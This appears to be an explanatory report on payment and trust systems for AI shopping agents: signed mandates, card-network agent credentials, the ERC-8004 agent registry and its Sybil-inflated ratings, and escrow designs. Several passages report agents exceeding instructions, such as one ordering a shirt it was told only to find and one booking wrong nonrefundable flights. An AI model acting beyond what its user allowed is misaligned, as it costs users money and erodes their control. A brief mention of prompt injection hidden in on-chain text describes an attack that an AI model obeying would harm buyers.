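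AP2 seems to be little used so far. It is an optional part of the Universal Commerce Protocol, a wider system for shopping through agents, and is active there only if both the shop and the agent's platform support it. AP2's sample agents use mock payment providers, and its documentation describes purchases that users fully delegate to agents as a near-future use.

### What the card networks add

AP2 relies on other systems to decide which agents a shop should deal with, and the card networks have begun to supply them. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which dates from October 2025, an agent signs the messages it sends to a shop's website, so the shop can distinguish a Visa-verified agent from an unknown bot that may be copying prices or testing stolen cards. *Protocol Deep Dive*, an anonymous technical comparison, notes that the signature shows that the agent is authentic, whereas an AP2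 mandate also shows what the shopper allowed.

Mastercard's Agent Pay accepts payments only from registered agents, which pay with a token instead of the card number. Mastercard wants this token to represent whichever card the customer has chosen, so the customer keeps that card's rewards, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026).

Mastercard also developed Verifiable Intent with Google and contributed it to FIDO. It links a customer's key to a signed statement of what the agent may do, which the shop, the card network and the bank that issued the card can each check for themselves. Nishant Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the way to define and communicate permission and Verifiable Intent as the way to prove it. The distinction is fairly slight, since AP2's mandates are also signed proof.

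In October 2026 American Express announced its Intent Intelligence Framework. Begeek's *Achats par IA* (2026) describes it as a system that checks that a purchase fits the customer's preferences and limits before the agent completes it. Preferences are harder to check than limits because a customer may never have written them down.

| System | What it attests | Who checks | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
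| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | A verified agent sent this request | The shop | Visa has live agent purchases in Europe |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | A registered agent is using this card token | Mastercard and the card's issuer | Enabled at all of Mastercard's European issuers |
| Mastercard Verifiable Intent | The customer approved these limits | Shop, network and issuer | Under development at FIDO |
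| American Express Intent Intelligence Framework | The purchase fits the customer's wishes and limits | American Express | Announced and in development |

The European figures come from *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026), which reports that Visa announced live purchases in July with more than 30 card issuers and merchants. Agents may not have used every enabled card. Birch also mentions a recent payment, the first in Denmark made entirely by an AI agent.

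Many agent purchases still need a person's approval. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet reached more American Express customers in December 2026, and they must confirm every purchase before the agent checks out (Apetrei, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders*). Shoppers may prefer this. In a survey reported in PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), 56% of consumers said they would let an agent search and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise a payment.

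### Know Your Agent

Banks must verify who their customers are, which is known as "know your customer". Companies that sell identity checks now offer a similar service for software, which they call Know Your Agent. *Experian Agent Trust™* (Peters, 2026) describes the credit bureau Experian's version, which links a verified consumer to a device and to the agent acting for that consumer. A shop receives a token with a real-time signal about identity, consent and fraud risk, and a registry keeps evaluating the agent's behaviour.

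This link could make it harder for a cheat to start again under new keys. A shop can connect the new identity with the old one if both lead back to the same verified person. The cheat would then need to borrow or steal someone else's identity, as some banned Taobao sellers did.

A behaviour score is less useful for judging competence. An agent may have paid for a thousand orders without any sign of fraud and still have bought the wrong thing in fifty of them. Its provider might also replace the AI model overnight, and the score would then be based on a model the agent no longer uses.

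KYAPay, from the payments company Skyfire, combines a verified identity, permission to pay, and limits on amount, time and merchant in a single token. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, which promotes identity systems that no single company controls, explains that an agent can use the token to get past bot filters and login pages without opening an account at each shop. KYAPay's developers have demonstrated a prototype with Visa.

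A signed permission can outlast the principal's consent. If the agent in the earlier server purchase had carried a signed mandate for its original limit, the seller could have verified the signature without learning that the company had since lowered the limit. AP2 recommends that an open mandate last only as long as the agent needs to finish its task. A short mandate is enough to buy sneakers that are in stock, but an agent told to wait for a price below $100 may need one that lasts for months.

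MCP-I, which adds identity checks to a common protocol for connecting AI models to other software, instead verifies at each action that the agent still has permission. This check would have detected the lower limit if the company had recorded it. But it also makes purchases depend on the checking service, which could block legitimate ones if it failed and might learn where an agent shops.

Many agents will act for companies, and Birch warns that a credential is worth little if the chain of authority behind it starts with a shell company. Registering an agent with a card network does not by itself give a shop legally recognised proof of whom the agent represents. Birch thinks Europe's new digital identity system could provide that proof. European banks must accept the system's identity wallets by November 2027. But DIF notes that the wallets are designed for a person to approve each transaction,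 so they cannot yet express a permission such as €50 for groceries this week.

Most of these checks concern the buyer, while the seller is usually an established shop. These checks would not help the seed company much, which needs to know about the seller of the wheat photographs. Birch points out that a buyer's agent also has to check whether a business is real and whether the bank account belongs to it. AP2 can restrict an agent to a list of sellers, but someone must first decide who belongs on it.

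### Flights for the wrong weekend

In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Shlomit Wagman (2026) imagines a family that asks an agent to plan a vacation for up to $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags. Each payment is within the budget, and each company delivers what the agent ordered. Wagman concludes that a signature can prove what the family authorised but not that the agent understood their wishes or acted in their interest.

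AP2's checks would probably pass these flights. Its standard limits cover the seller, the items, the price, the payment method and the date of payment, but not the date of travel or whether the fare is refundable. The family could approve a list of particular flights, but if they already knew which flights they wanted, they would have little need for an agent to plan the trip. If the agent chose the flights and then asked them to sign, they would have to notice the wrong date themselves, just as they would when booking without an agent.

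Signed mandates work better when an agent has no permission to buy. Aashis Luitel gives an example in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). A shopper tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders it anyway. The shop accepts the order because the shopper connected the agent to their account weeks earlier, and the instruction not to buy never leaves the agent's provider. If the shop had required a signed Checkout Mandate for that purchase, the agent would not have had a valid one to present.

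Luitel recommends turning each request into limits that other companies can enforce, such as 15 minutes of searching and no purchase, and showing those limits to the user before the agent starts. A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would direct NIST, the US standards agency, to identify or develop standards for verifying this kind of delegation.

### What better evidence can settle

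Signed mandates can be useful without preventing every mistake. Kaushik argues that banks and regulators need to know what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do and whether the purchase stayed within those bounds, and that structured evidence will make disputes easier to resolve. If a shopper denies asking for sneakers, the bank can check the signed mandate, and if the shop sends the wrong size, the bank can check the shop's signed offer. Such complaints are common, and settling them quickly would leave more time for harder ones.

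The same evidence could hurt the family whose agent booked the wrong flights. Without a mandate, they might argue that they never authorised the booking, but if they signed one, the airline can show that they approved a $5,000 budget that didn't specify dates. The mandate shows that the agent had authority, while the instruction it misread may exist only in a private chat. Someone still has to decide who pays, even if the signature is valid.

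AP2 also leaves much of the dispute process to others. Its specification explains how to verify the mandates and receipts afterwards, but not how long companies must keep them or how a bank should weigh them. AP2 gives banks no automatic way to retrieve the Checkout Mandate from the shop or the agent.

### Richer mandates and a pause before risky choices

Wagman proposes mandates that also record the user's priorities, the trade-offs they would accept and the choices that need their approval, such as nonrefundable purchases. AP2 can accommodate this because anyone can define a new kind of limit by specifying its name, data format and checking procedure. A limit on refundability would be fairly easy to write if airlines labelled their fares consistently.

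A shop that does not recognise a limit must treat it as not met, and can then ask the shopper to confirm the purchase. This is sensible, because a shop could otherwise get around a limit by ignoring it. But until most airlines support the new limit, a family that uses it will get many more requests for approval.

Other wishes are harder to turn into rules. "Near the beach" might mean ten minutes on foot or by car, and no program can reliably check whether a hotel is relaxing. People also leave out things they take for granted, and as in Anthropic's book-trading experiment, an agent may know little about its user's tastes after a short chat. If the agent then drafts a detailed mandate, it may include its own misunderstandings, and the user may sign without noticing them.

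The Legal Context Protocol, an open standard from September 2026, records the terms that a merchant offered and the agent accepted. It also holds high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them, according to PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026). For the family's trip, the record should show that the agent accepted a fare without checked bags. If the price triggered a hold, the family would also have a chance to notice the wrong weekend before the purchase went through.

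Price alone is a crude test of when to ask. An interruption is worthwhile if

p × L > a,

where p is the chance that the agent has misunderstood, L is the loss the user could not undo, and a is the cost of interrupting them. Suppose p is 2% and an interruption costs the user $2 worth of attention. A nonrefundable $1,200 flight has an expected loss of $24, so the agent should ask. If the airline would refund the same flight for a $50 fee, the expected loss is only $1, and the agent can go ahead. A rule that looked only at the price would treat both flights alike.

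Approval also becomes less useful with repetition. Visa's chief product and strategy officer, Jack Forestell, expects that after a customer has approved a thousand purchases, the agent will ask, "Do you want me to just not check?" (The Next Web, *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*). By then, the customer may have stopped reading the requests, and a confirmation given out of habit produces the same valid signature as a careful one.

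### Privacy, and who can refuse an agent

AP2 gives each company only part of the record. If a shopper has approved three shops, the agent can show each shop its own entry and replace the others with hashes, adding dummy hashes to hide how many shops were approved. The credential provider sees the shop and the amount but not the goods, so a bank could learn that someone spent $60 at a pharmacy without learning which medicine they bought. In a dispute, someone can use the matching hash to link the payment details to the goods.

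A spending limit is sensitive because a shop that knew a shopper would pay $200 for a pair of sneakers might stop offering them for $180. AP2 puts the limit in the Payment Mandate, which goes to the companies handling the payment only after the shop has signed its price. But a shop that acts as its own payment processor might learn the limit before the customer's next visit.

Richer mandates would make this problem worse, since they would describe a person's plans and preferences in more detail. Wagman wants companies to be able to verify the relevant limits without seeing the user's private instructions, while Luitel wants the agent's provider to preserve the original request. That request might settle an argument over the wrong weekend, but the same chat could mention an illness or a divorce. EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for chip cards, has published a draft framework for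 agent payments. It includes a service through which companies involved in a card payment could register and retrieve what a consumer had authorised, even before the purchase. Such a service might hold records of what people planned to buy as well as what they bought.

The companies that issue credentials can also decide which agents get to trade. An agent that Mastercard has not registered cannot use Agent Pay, and a small developer may struggle to get onto every shop's list of trusted providers. A poor score in a registry like Experian's could shut an agent out of many shops, even if the score was wrong.

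Shops may also have commercial reasons to refuse agents. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's Comet browser secretly accessed customers' accounts and disguised AI activity as human browsing. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to sell more advertisements. Amazon earned $56.2 billion from advertising in 2024, according to DIF, and an agent that ignores advertisements threatens that income. Signed credentials would make it harder for an agent to pose as a person, but also easier for a shop to turn away every agent except its own.

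Competition between credential systems might limit this power, though it would also make more work for shops. In October 2026 the software company Sierra announced another standard, the Personal Agent Protocol, with Meta, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. Stripe and Shopify had already joined Visa's rival protocol, according to *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (Dina, 2026). *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the three companies are working to make their systems compatible. An agent accepted by one network could then trade more widely. An agent that none of them accepts, perhaps the one selling the wheat photographs, would still need a registry open to anyone.

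## ERC-8004: an open registry of agents and their ratings

ERC-8004 is a standard for an open registry of agents and their ratings. Anyone can list or rate an agent without applying to a company first. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed the standard in *ERC-8004* for Ethereum, a blockchain that runs smart contracts. They wanted agents from different organisations to be able to find and choose one another without already trusting each other. According to CryptoSlate, Ethereum's official account said that AI services could then "interoperate without gatekeepers".

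### Three registries

The identity registry gives each agent a numbered non-fungible token, a unique blockchain token that its owner can sell. The token points to a registration file, which describes what the agent does and how to contact it. The reputation registry collects ratings. The validation registry is meant to let an agent ask a third party to check a piece of work and publish a result from 0 to 100.

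Storing data on a blockchain is expensive, so the registries keep only the essentials there and link to the rest.

| Registry | On the blockchain | Usually only linked |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's number, its owner and the link to its file | Description, services and contact addresses |
| Reputation | The reviewer's wallet, the rating and up to two tags | Written review, task details and any proof of payment |
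| Validation | The validator, the agent and the result | The work itself and the validator's evidence |

A linked review can come with a hash that reveals any later change, but the hash cannot show that the review was true or restore the file if the host deletes it.

In the first draft, a seller that accepted a task had to authorise the customer to rate it. In *ERC-8004*, a public discussion of the standard, one group of developers argued that a similar rule in a later draft discouraged feedback without stopping Sybil identities. The contract now in use has no such rule and lets anyone rate an agent except its owner or authorised operator. A seller that controls permissions could withhold them from customers likely to complain, but without permissions, strangers who have never dealt with the seller can also rate it.

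### Mostly empty entries

The first two registries went live on Ethereum in January 2026 and now run on more than twenty networks, according to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from the blockchain company Alchemy. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined three of those networks from launch to May 13, 2026, and found 173,473 registered agents. The three were Ethereum and two networks with lower fees, BNB Smart Chain and Base.

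Only 3% of these agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that declared at least one service. On Ethereum 53% of agents had never had a file, and on Base 37%. On BNB Smart Chain most files were valid, but hardly any declared a service. The same description of a trading agent appeared in 49,187 registrations, almost all of them on that network.

Some platforms register identities in bulk and hand them out later, so an empty entry is not necessarily fraudulent. An account associated with one such platform, Nookplot, had transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 identities. But agents that got a file after registration nearly always got it within a day, so most older empty entries will probably stay empty.

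ASPERN, a site that tracks money managed by agents, has counted 941,317 registrations, of which 22% had a readable file. ASPERN may cover different networks, so the two counts are not directly comparable. When ASPERN contacted 2,579 computers that were supposed to host agents, 683 answered.

The standard doesn't require an entry to be an AI agent. One critic in the public discussion called it a registry of service endpoints, meaning network addresses where a program responds to requests. About a quarter of the readable descriptions on Ethereum had nothing to do with an agent.

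### Who writes the ratings

Xiong and colleagues also collected more than 150,000 ratings and looked for groups of reviewers that a single party might control. A new wallet usually can't do anything until someone sends it a little of the network's currency to pay fees. They traced these first payments back to their source and flagged reviewers whose money came from the same original wallet.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
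|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with no other ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

On BNB Smart Chain, 45 flagged wallets wrote nearly all the ratings. If a buyer ignored ratings from those wallets, more than three quarters of the rated agents would have no reputation.

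A shared source of money suggests coordination but does not prove it, because a cryptocurrency exchange can be the first funder of thousands of unrelated customers. Xiong and colleagues ignored funding from smart contracts, but the problem remains because exchanges often pay out withdrawals from ordinary wallets. The method also misses attackers who fund each wallet from a different source. The percentages could therefore be too high or too low.

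The reviewers' behaviour is stronger evidence. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave a perfect 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. Eighty independent customers are unlikely to have done that. Many of the rated agents also had nothing to sell. On Base, 11,800 of them, or 41%, had no registration file when the study ended.

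Some of the coordinated ratings may not have been meant to deceive buyers. One group of 20 wallets wrote about three quarters of all ratings on BNB Smart Chain, and most of its scores were 70, which would be a strange score for a seller to give itself. For agents there that also had other ratings, removing the flagged ones raised the score by a median of 9.1 points. On Ethereum, removing them lowered it by 11 points, and by 15.9 for agents with a valid file and a declared service. Customers are most likely to hire these agents, so deliberate inflation is a more plausible explanation on Ethereum.

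### Four conditions for a usable score

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an average rating must meet before a buyer can rely on it. The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale. Nobody must be able to move the average to any value they like by submitting a few false ratings. Each rating must come from a real transaction. Manipulating the score must cost more than it earns.

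Ratings are often not comparable, because the contract accepts almost any number and lets reviewers invent their own tags. Some reviewers entered a score out of 100, some a score out of 5, some a yes or no, and some revenue in dollars. An agent with a quality score of 95, a 1 for being reachable and revenue of $1,600 would have an average "rating" of 565. Averaging only ratings with the same tag does not solve this, because ratings tagged "review" on Ethereum mixed scores out of 5 with scores out of 100.

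**Robustness.** Suppose an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, and an attacker wants to move the mean to t with one more rating, v. The new mean is (nm + v)/(n + 1). Setting this equal to t gives

v = (n + 1)t − nm.

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. An attacker could bring that mean to zero with a single rating of −1,552 × 99.9, or about −155,000. The contract accepts values down to −10³⁸, so no realistic number of honest ratings would protect the agent. An earlier draft of the standard published by Ethereum limited scores to between 0 and 100, which would have blocked this attack.

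A limit would not solve the whole problem, though. If 100 is the highest possible rating, raising a mean from m to t takes

k = n(t − m)/(100 − t)

perfect scores, rounded up. An agent with two ratings averaging 85 needs only one more to reach 90. Real agents have so few ratings that one was also enough for the median agent on each network. Attackers do not even need a second wallet, because one reviewer can rate the same agent repeatedly. On Base, one did so 1,181 times.

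At least 98.7% of the ratings on each network came with neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. Some reviewers may have paid without saying so, so Xiong and colleagues checked whether reviewers on Base had ever made a payment, to any recipient, in the form that x402 uses. Only 6.2% had. The rest could have paid in some other way, but there is little sign that most reviewers were customers.

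Ratings with a claimed payment were no more trustworthy than ratings with no evidence. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of each group. The contract does not check the claim, and even a real payment may have gone into a shared escrow account that does not identify the agent.

The median cost of submitting a rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. One dishonest rating is usually enough to push an agent's score above 90, so these are also the median costs of such an attack. Among agents on Base whose income Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median agent had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of the attack.

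That comparison is rough, because past income differs from what a cheat could steal. The wheat example gives a more direct comparison. A seller that bought a high score on Base for about a quarter of a cent, took one $6 prepayment and delivered nothing would make back more than 2,000 times what it spent. Xiong and colleagues did not measure whether anyone had lost money because of a false score.

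### The designers' reply

Ethereum's draft of the standard warned that Sybil attacks could inflate the ratings of fake agents, and described the standard's contribution as making ratings public in a common format. The function that averages ratings now requires the caller to list the reviewers to include. The standard's designers never presented the raw average as a sign of trustworthiness. They expected other companies to rate the reviewers and build better scores from the public data.

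SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* gives the example of a buyer who trusts one service to test whether agents respond and ignores everyone else's ratings on that point. Quicknode (2026) describes a registry-browsing website that counts only ratings with approved tags and scores between 0 and 100. This filter would reject the rating of −155,000 but accept a perfect score from a newly created wallet.

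This is a reasonable defence of the standard, and the public data has a clear advantage over a marketplace's private records because outsiders can check it. Xiong and colleagues found the 80 wallets on Base without asking anyone's permission, while an outsider who suspected fake reviews on Taobao would need Alibaba's help to trace them.

But the defence does not help a buyer much yet. Xiong and colleagues point out that the expected system for rating reviewers does not exist, and that scores which companies calculate from the same ratings have the same faults. A buyer can safely rely on reviewers it knows, but the seed company's agent has never bought photographs and knows none. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that agents rarely rated one another, so the seed company's agent could not learn much from other agents' experience either.

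If one company produced a reliable score, most buyers might depend on it. Sellers would then need that company's approval in practice, much as they now need a card network's. According to Singh, early participants in the discussion opposed a single official score partly because it could create a monopoly. Competing scores would reduce that risk, but each buyer would have to decide which to trust.

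### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues shared their findings with the Ethereum team and proposed six changes.

| Weakness | Proposed repair |
|---|---|
| Empty entries look like working agents | A standard test of whether an agent is live, with inactive ones hidden from searches |
| Ratings use different scales | A list of tags with fixed units and ranges, including one for overall quality |
| One rating can move the average | A median or trimmed mean, and a limit on each reviewer's influence |
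| Reviewers need not be customers | A verifiable payment or task behind each rating |
| False ratings cost almost nothing | A deposit that a false reviewer loses, or more weight for larger payments |
| One party can control many reviewers | A limit on the combined influence of wallets with the same funder or verified identity |

They did not build or test these repairs, and some would work only in combination. A median is much harder to distort than a mean, since an attacker needs about as many false ratings as there are honest ones. For the agent with 1,552 ratings, that many false ratings would still cost only about $4.20 at Base's median price. A limit per reviewer would force the attacker to use more wallets, so the rule about shared funding also matters. But attackers who know that rule can fund their wallets from different sources, and the rule might count honest customers of one exchange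 as a single reviewer.

Proof of payment would at least exclude reviewers who had never paid anyone. However, a seller can pay its own agent from another wallet and get the money back, so a false review would cost it only the fees. Giving more weight to large payments has the same weakness, because the seller can send itself $1,000 as easily as $1.

Raising the price of a rating would also deter honest customers. A rating would have to cost more than $6 to deter a seller from buying a false one to win a $6 order, and no honest customer would pay that much to review a $6 purchase. A refundable deposit avoids this problem because honest reviewers get it back, but someone then has to decide which ratings are false. For the wheat photographs, that means deciding whether the labels are correct.

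*AgentValve* (2026) proposes limiting Sybil identities through a network of trust between agents. Suppose honest agents will risk at most $50 in total on a particular group of agents. If a cheat in that group creates a thousand more identities, the limit remains $50 because no honest agent has extended trust to the new ones. An honest seller that nobody knows would also start with no trust and would need someone to take the first risk.

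### When an honest rating misleads

Agent identities are tokens, and their ratings go with them when the owner sells, so a seller can buy a good reputation instead of faking one. In the simulated shop described earlier, sellers changed identity to escape bad ratings. Here they could also take over someone else's good record. Singh advises buyers to check whether an agent has changed owners before they trust its history.

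Old ratings, like Experian's behaviour scores, may also describe a model that the agent no longer uses. Even the same model can do a task well one day and badly the next, which led one participant in the public discussion to question the whole idea of rating agents. Ratings can still be useful when quality varies, as restaurant reviews are, but a buyer would need many recent ratings for similar work, and most agents have only a few of any kind.

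An agent's rating on one network does not predict its rating on another either. Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and the agents' scores on the two networks showed almost no correlation (0.05). Nearly all of them scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, but their scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100.

Attackers can also use the registry to target the buyer's agent. Later in the *ERC-8004* discussion, a developer warned that text stored on a blockchain could carry a prompt injection. Nobody can erase that text, even after someone reports it, whereas a marketplace can delete a malicious listing.

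### The missing validation registry

Validation would address the problem that ratings leave open by having validators check the work itself. They might repeat a computation and lose a deposit if they reported the result dishonestly. They could also check a cryptographic proof or rely on a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that can prove what code it ran.

This registry is not yet in general use. Xiong and colleagues found no deployment on the main networks during their study. In April 2026, Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed it only on test networks, where tokens have no real value, while its developers finished the part that handles trusted hardware. Singh reported in September that the developers had withdrawn the registry for rework and that it was still missing from the official set. The standard remained a draft. When Xiong and colleagues updated their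 paper in October, the repairs they proposed were still recommendations for a future revision.

In the meantime, some developers in the discussion have built their own substitutes, in which an agent deposits money before it accepts work and loses the deposit to the customer if reviewers find that it failed. These systems could send the reviewers' verdicts to the registry as ratings, which would at least come from jobs with money at stake.

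Under Ethereum's draft, the seller requests each validation check and names the validator, so the wheat seller could name a friend, or another wallet of its own, and receive a score of 100. A working validation registry would record who gave the score, but the buyer would still have to know whether that validator was honest and could tell rust from septoria. The draft leaves validators' pay and penalties to whoever runs each validation service.

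## Payment holds for work done by agents: smart-contract escrow and its evaluators

A buyer that cannot rely on a seller's ratings can hold back its money until someone has checked the work. The most widely used payment protocol for agents, x402, doesn't allow this because it pays the seller immediately. Several newer designs add a hold, but they differ in who can release the money and what happens if that party does nothing.

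### Paying for a web request with x402

x402 is named after a long-dormant response code for web servers, 402, which means "Payment Required". A server that charges one cent for a weather forecast sends this code with its price, and the agent repeats its request with signed permission to take the money. The facilitator that settles the payment also covers the network fee. In version 2, which the Agentic AI Foundation's *402 Payment Required* describes, the price, the signed permission and the receipt all travel in the headers of ordinary web messages.

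*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments on the Base network in the 280 days to June 23, 2026. They totaled $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each. But much of this was probably not trade. In 21% of the payments, the money went from a wallet to itself or around a closed loop, and in another 64% the payer and the recipient belonged to the same group of linked wallets. In one group, a funder put $10,000 into 337 wallets, which made 31.5 million payments to a single address, and 98% of what that address received went back to the funder. Facilitators cover the network fees, so a company can inflate its payment count almost for free.

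Some payments between linked wallets may come from real customers, because a platform can fund all its users' wallets from one account. Ling and colleagues therefore give a range for independent trade, from $188,000 to $20.3 million.

Estimates of the typical payment also vary. Visa counted $15.0 million in adjusted volume over 109.6 million payments, or about 14 cents each, while Cryptopolitan reports an average of just under 4 cents for August 2026. A small number of larger payments make up most of the value. Payments above $1 accounted for about 95% of it by early 2026, according to Chainalysis figures reported by crypto.news.

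Instant, final payment suits a one-cent forecast. Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026), in *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, argue that it fails for flights, repairs and freelance work, which cost more, are often canceled, and are delivered some time after the order. A seller paid through x402 can refund the buyer only by choosing to send a new payment. If the seed company paid this way for wheat photographs that the seller needed a week to label, and the photographs never came, nothing in the protocol would return the money.

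### Job escrow with an evaluator

Virtuals Protocol, a platform for creating AI agents, runs an escrow system called the Agent Commerce Protocol. According to *SoK*, the buyer and seller agents first negotiate and sign an agreement. The escrow then holds the payment and the work while an evaluator agent compares the work with the agreement. After the evaluation, the escrow pays the seller or refunds the buyer.

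*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, February 2026), a draft Ethereum standard, turns this idea into a contract that other platforms could use. It defines a job with a buyer, a seller and a single evaluator, which can itself be a smart contract. For the wheat order, the seed company's agent would create a job that describes the photographs and names the seller, the evaluator and a deadline. Once both sides had agreed on a price of $6, the agent would pay it into the contract. The seller would then submit a hash of the finished dataset, and the evaluator would inspect the files.

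| State of the job | Where the money is | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Open | With the buyer | The buyer pays into the contract or cancels |
| Funded | In the contract | The seller submits work, the evaluator rejects the job, or the deadline passes |
| Submitted | In the contract | The evaluator approves or rejects the work, or the deadline passes |
| Completed | With the seller, minus fees | Nothing |
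| Rejected | With the buyer | Nothing |
| Expired | With the buyer | Nothing |

The buyer cannot withdraw its money between paying and the deadline, so the seller can start work without fear that the buyer will change its mind. The buyer also cannot release the money to the seller, even when it is satisfied with the work. In *ERC-8183*, a public discussion of the proposal, one developer asked why buyers can't do this, since direct release would be faster and more private when nobody disagrees.

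The deadline in ERC-8183 favours the buyer. Once it passes, anyone can trigger a refund to the buyer, even if the seller delivered on time and the evaluator never looked at the work. Alipay, by contrast, pays the seller if the buyer doesn't respond. The ERC-8183 contract holds only the money and a hash, so the buyer may already have the photographs when the refund is made. A careful seller would send the files only to the evaluator, who could pass them on after approval, and would insist on a deadline that leaves time for the inspection.

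Before starting work, the seller also has to check the buyer's choice of evaluator and any hook the buyer has attached, which is an extra program that runs before and after most steps. A buyer may name itself as the evaluator, and could then reject good work and keep it. A faulty or malicious hook can block the seller's submission or the evaluator's approval until the deadline, when the refund becomes available. Crapis and colleagues advise buyers to use well-known hooks, but the seller has more to lose from a bad one.

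Platforms may charge a fee only when the evaluator approves a job. The sample code published with the proposal applies the same rule to the evaluator's fee. At a rate of 5%, the evaluator would earn 30 cents for approving the wheat order and nothing for rejecting it, which gives it a reason to approve doubtful work. Developers in the *ERC-8183* discussion replaced the percentage in their test contract with a fixed fee per evaluation for small jobs. A fixed fee would also remove the bias toward approval if the evaluator received it for rejections too.

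The ERC-8183 proposal makes verdicts final, with no appeals procedure. *VCAP* (Stone, 2026) proposes a similar sequence with a human fallback. If the automated verifier does not answer within a time limit, 30 minutes by default, the money stays in escrow until a person decides, so neither side loses automatically. Someone has to pay the reviewer, however. VCAP is an individual's submission to the IETF, which develops internet standards, and has no official standing. The March 2026 version was due to expire that September.

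### Authorize now, capture later

Card payments have long used another kind of hold. A hotel can have a guest's bank set money aside at check-in (authorization) and then collect it at checkout (capture). In 2025, Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and Shopify, which provides software for online shops, introduced the Commerce Payments Protocol to do the same with stablecoins.

An operator, often a company working for the shop, submits the transactions. The buyer signs a statement that specifies the recipient, the currency, the maximum amount, the deadlines and the operator allowed to act. The contract rejects any payment that does not match this statement.

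| Operation | Who starts it | What happens to the money |
|---|---|---|
| Authorize | Operator, with the buyer's signature | It moves from the buyer into escrow |
| Capture | Operator | It moves from escrow to the seller |
| Charge | Operator, with the buyer's signature | It moves from the buyer to the seller in one step |
| Void | Operator | Whatever is left in escrow returns to the buyer |
| Reclaim | Buyer, after the authorization expires | Whatever is left in escrow returns to the buyer |
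| Refund | Operator, before a final deadline | The buyer gets back money that the seller had received |

For a $120 order of three items, the operator could authorize $120, capture $80 when two items ship, and void the remaining $40 if the third has sold out.

Shopify argues that users do not need to trust the operator. The operator cannot send the money to a different recipient, and if it disappears, the buyer can reclaim the money after the authorization expires. But the contract checks only amounts and dates, not delivery, so the operator can side with the shop and capture the payment before anything ships. The buyer then needs a refund, which the shop or the operator has to fund.

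### A plane ticket with two deadlines

The Agentic Settlement Protocol applies this kind of hold to purchases that depend on a seller's booking system. Its designers work at XDC AI, which would be the first operator. They published a draft dated August 31, 2026, and have not yet measured how the system performs in use.

A flight reservation lapses if the airline has not issued the ticket by a certain time, while the escrow hold has an expiry of its own. If the hold ends first, the airline might issue the ticket just as the buyer takes back the fare. If the reservation ends first, the buyer's money may sit in escrow for a seat that the airline has already released. Mohammadkhani and colleagues add an earlier deadline, after which the seller's system may no longer issue the ticket:

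last time to issue + M < end of the hold ≤ end of the reservation − δ

M is the time needed to submit the capture and finalize it on the blockchain, estimated at under five minutes. δ allows for clocks that disagree by up to 30 seconds. If the reservation ends at 18:00, the hold could end at 17:59 and the last ticket could go out at 17:53. A booking system that keeps a slot for only three minutes cannot use escrow and has to take the payment in one step.

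The rule works only if the operator submits the capture on time. If its computers fail, the buyer could end up with both the ticket and the money, and the operator would have to pay the airline from its own funds.

The draft gives the example of a $512.40 purchase with a 1.5% fee. When the operator captures the payment, the seller receives $504.71, and the operator shares the other $7.69 with whoever referred the buyer. If the traveller then cancelled and the fare rules let the airline keep $150, the operator would refund $362.40. The airline's system calculates the refund, so the buyer has to trust the airline to apply its rules correctly. The family in Wagman's example, whose agent booked nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend, would get nothing back.

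By this time, the fare has left escrow. The operator takes the refund first from the seller's account, then from a reserve withheld from the seller's earlier sales, then from sales money it has not yet paid out, and finally from its own pool. To protect the pool, the operator limits how much each seller might owe in refunds, and it counts each offer towards the limit when it makes the offer. Otherwise, a seller with $90,000 outstanding and a limit of $100,000 could receive a hundred $1,000 orders at once and end up with $190,000 outstanding.

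### What an evaluator can check

All these designs can move money correctly and still pay for bad work. How well an evaluator can prevent this depends on the release condition.

| Release condition | Example | Who can check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checkable | Software passes agreed tests | A program | The seller may pass the test without doing the job |
| Checkable by sampling | Labels on ten thousand photographs | An expert or a capable AI model | Honest work also contains errors |
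| A matter of taste | A logo the buyer likes | The buyer or an arbiter | Nobody can prove a verdict wrong |

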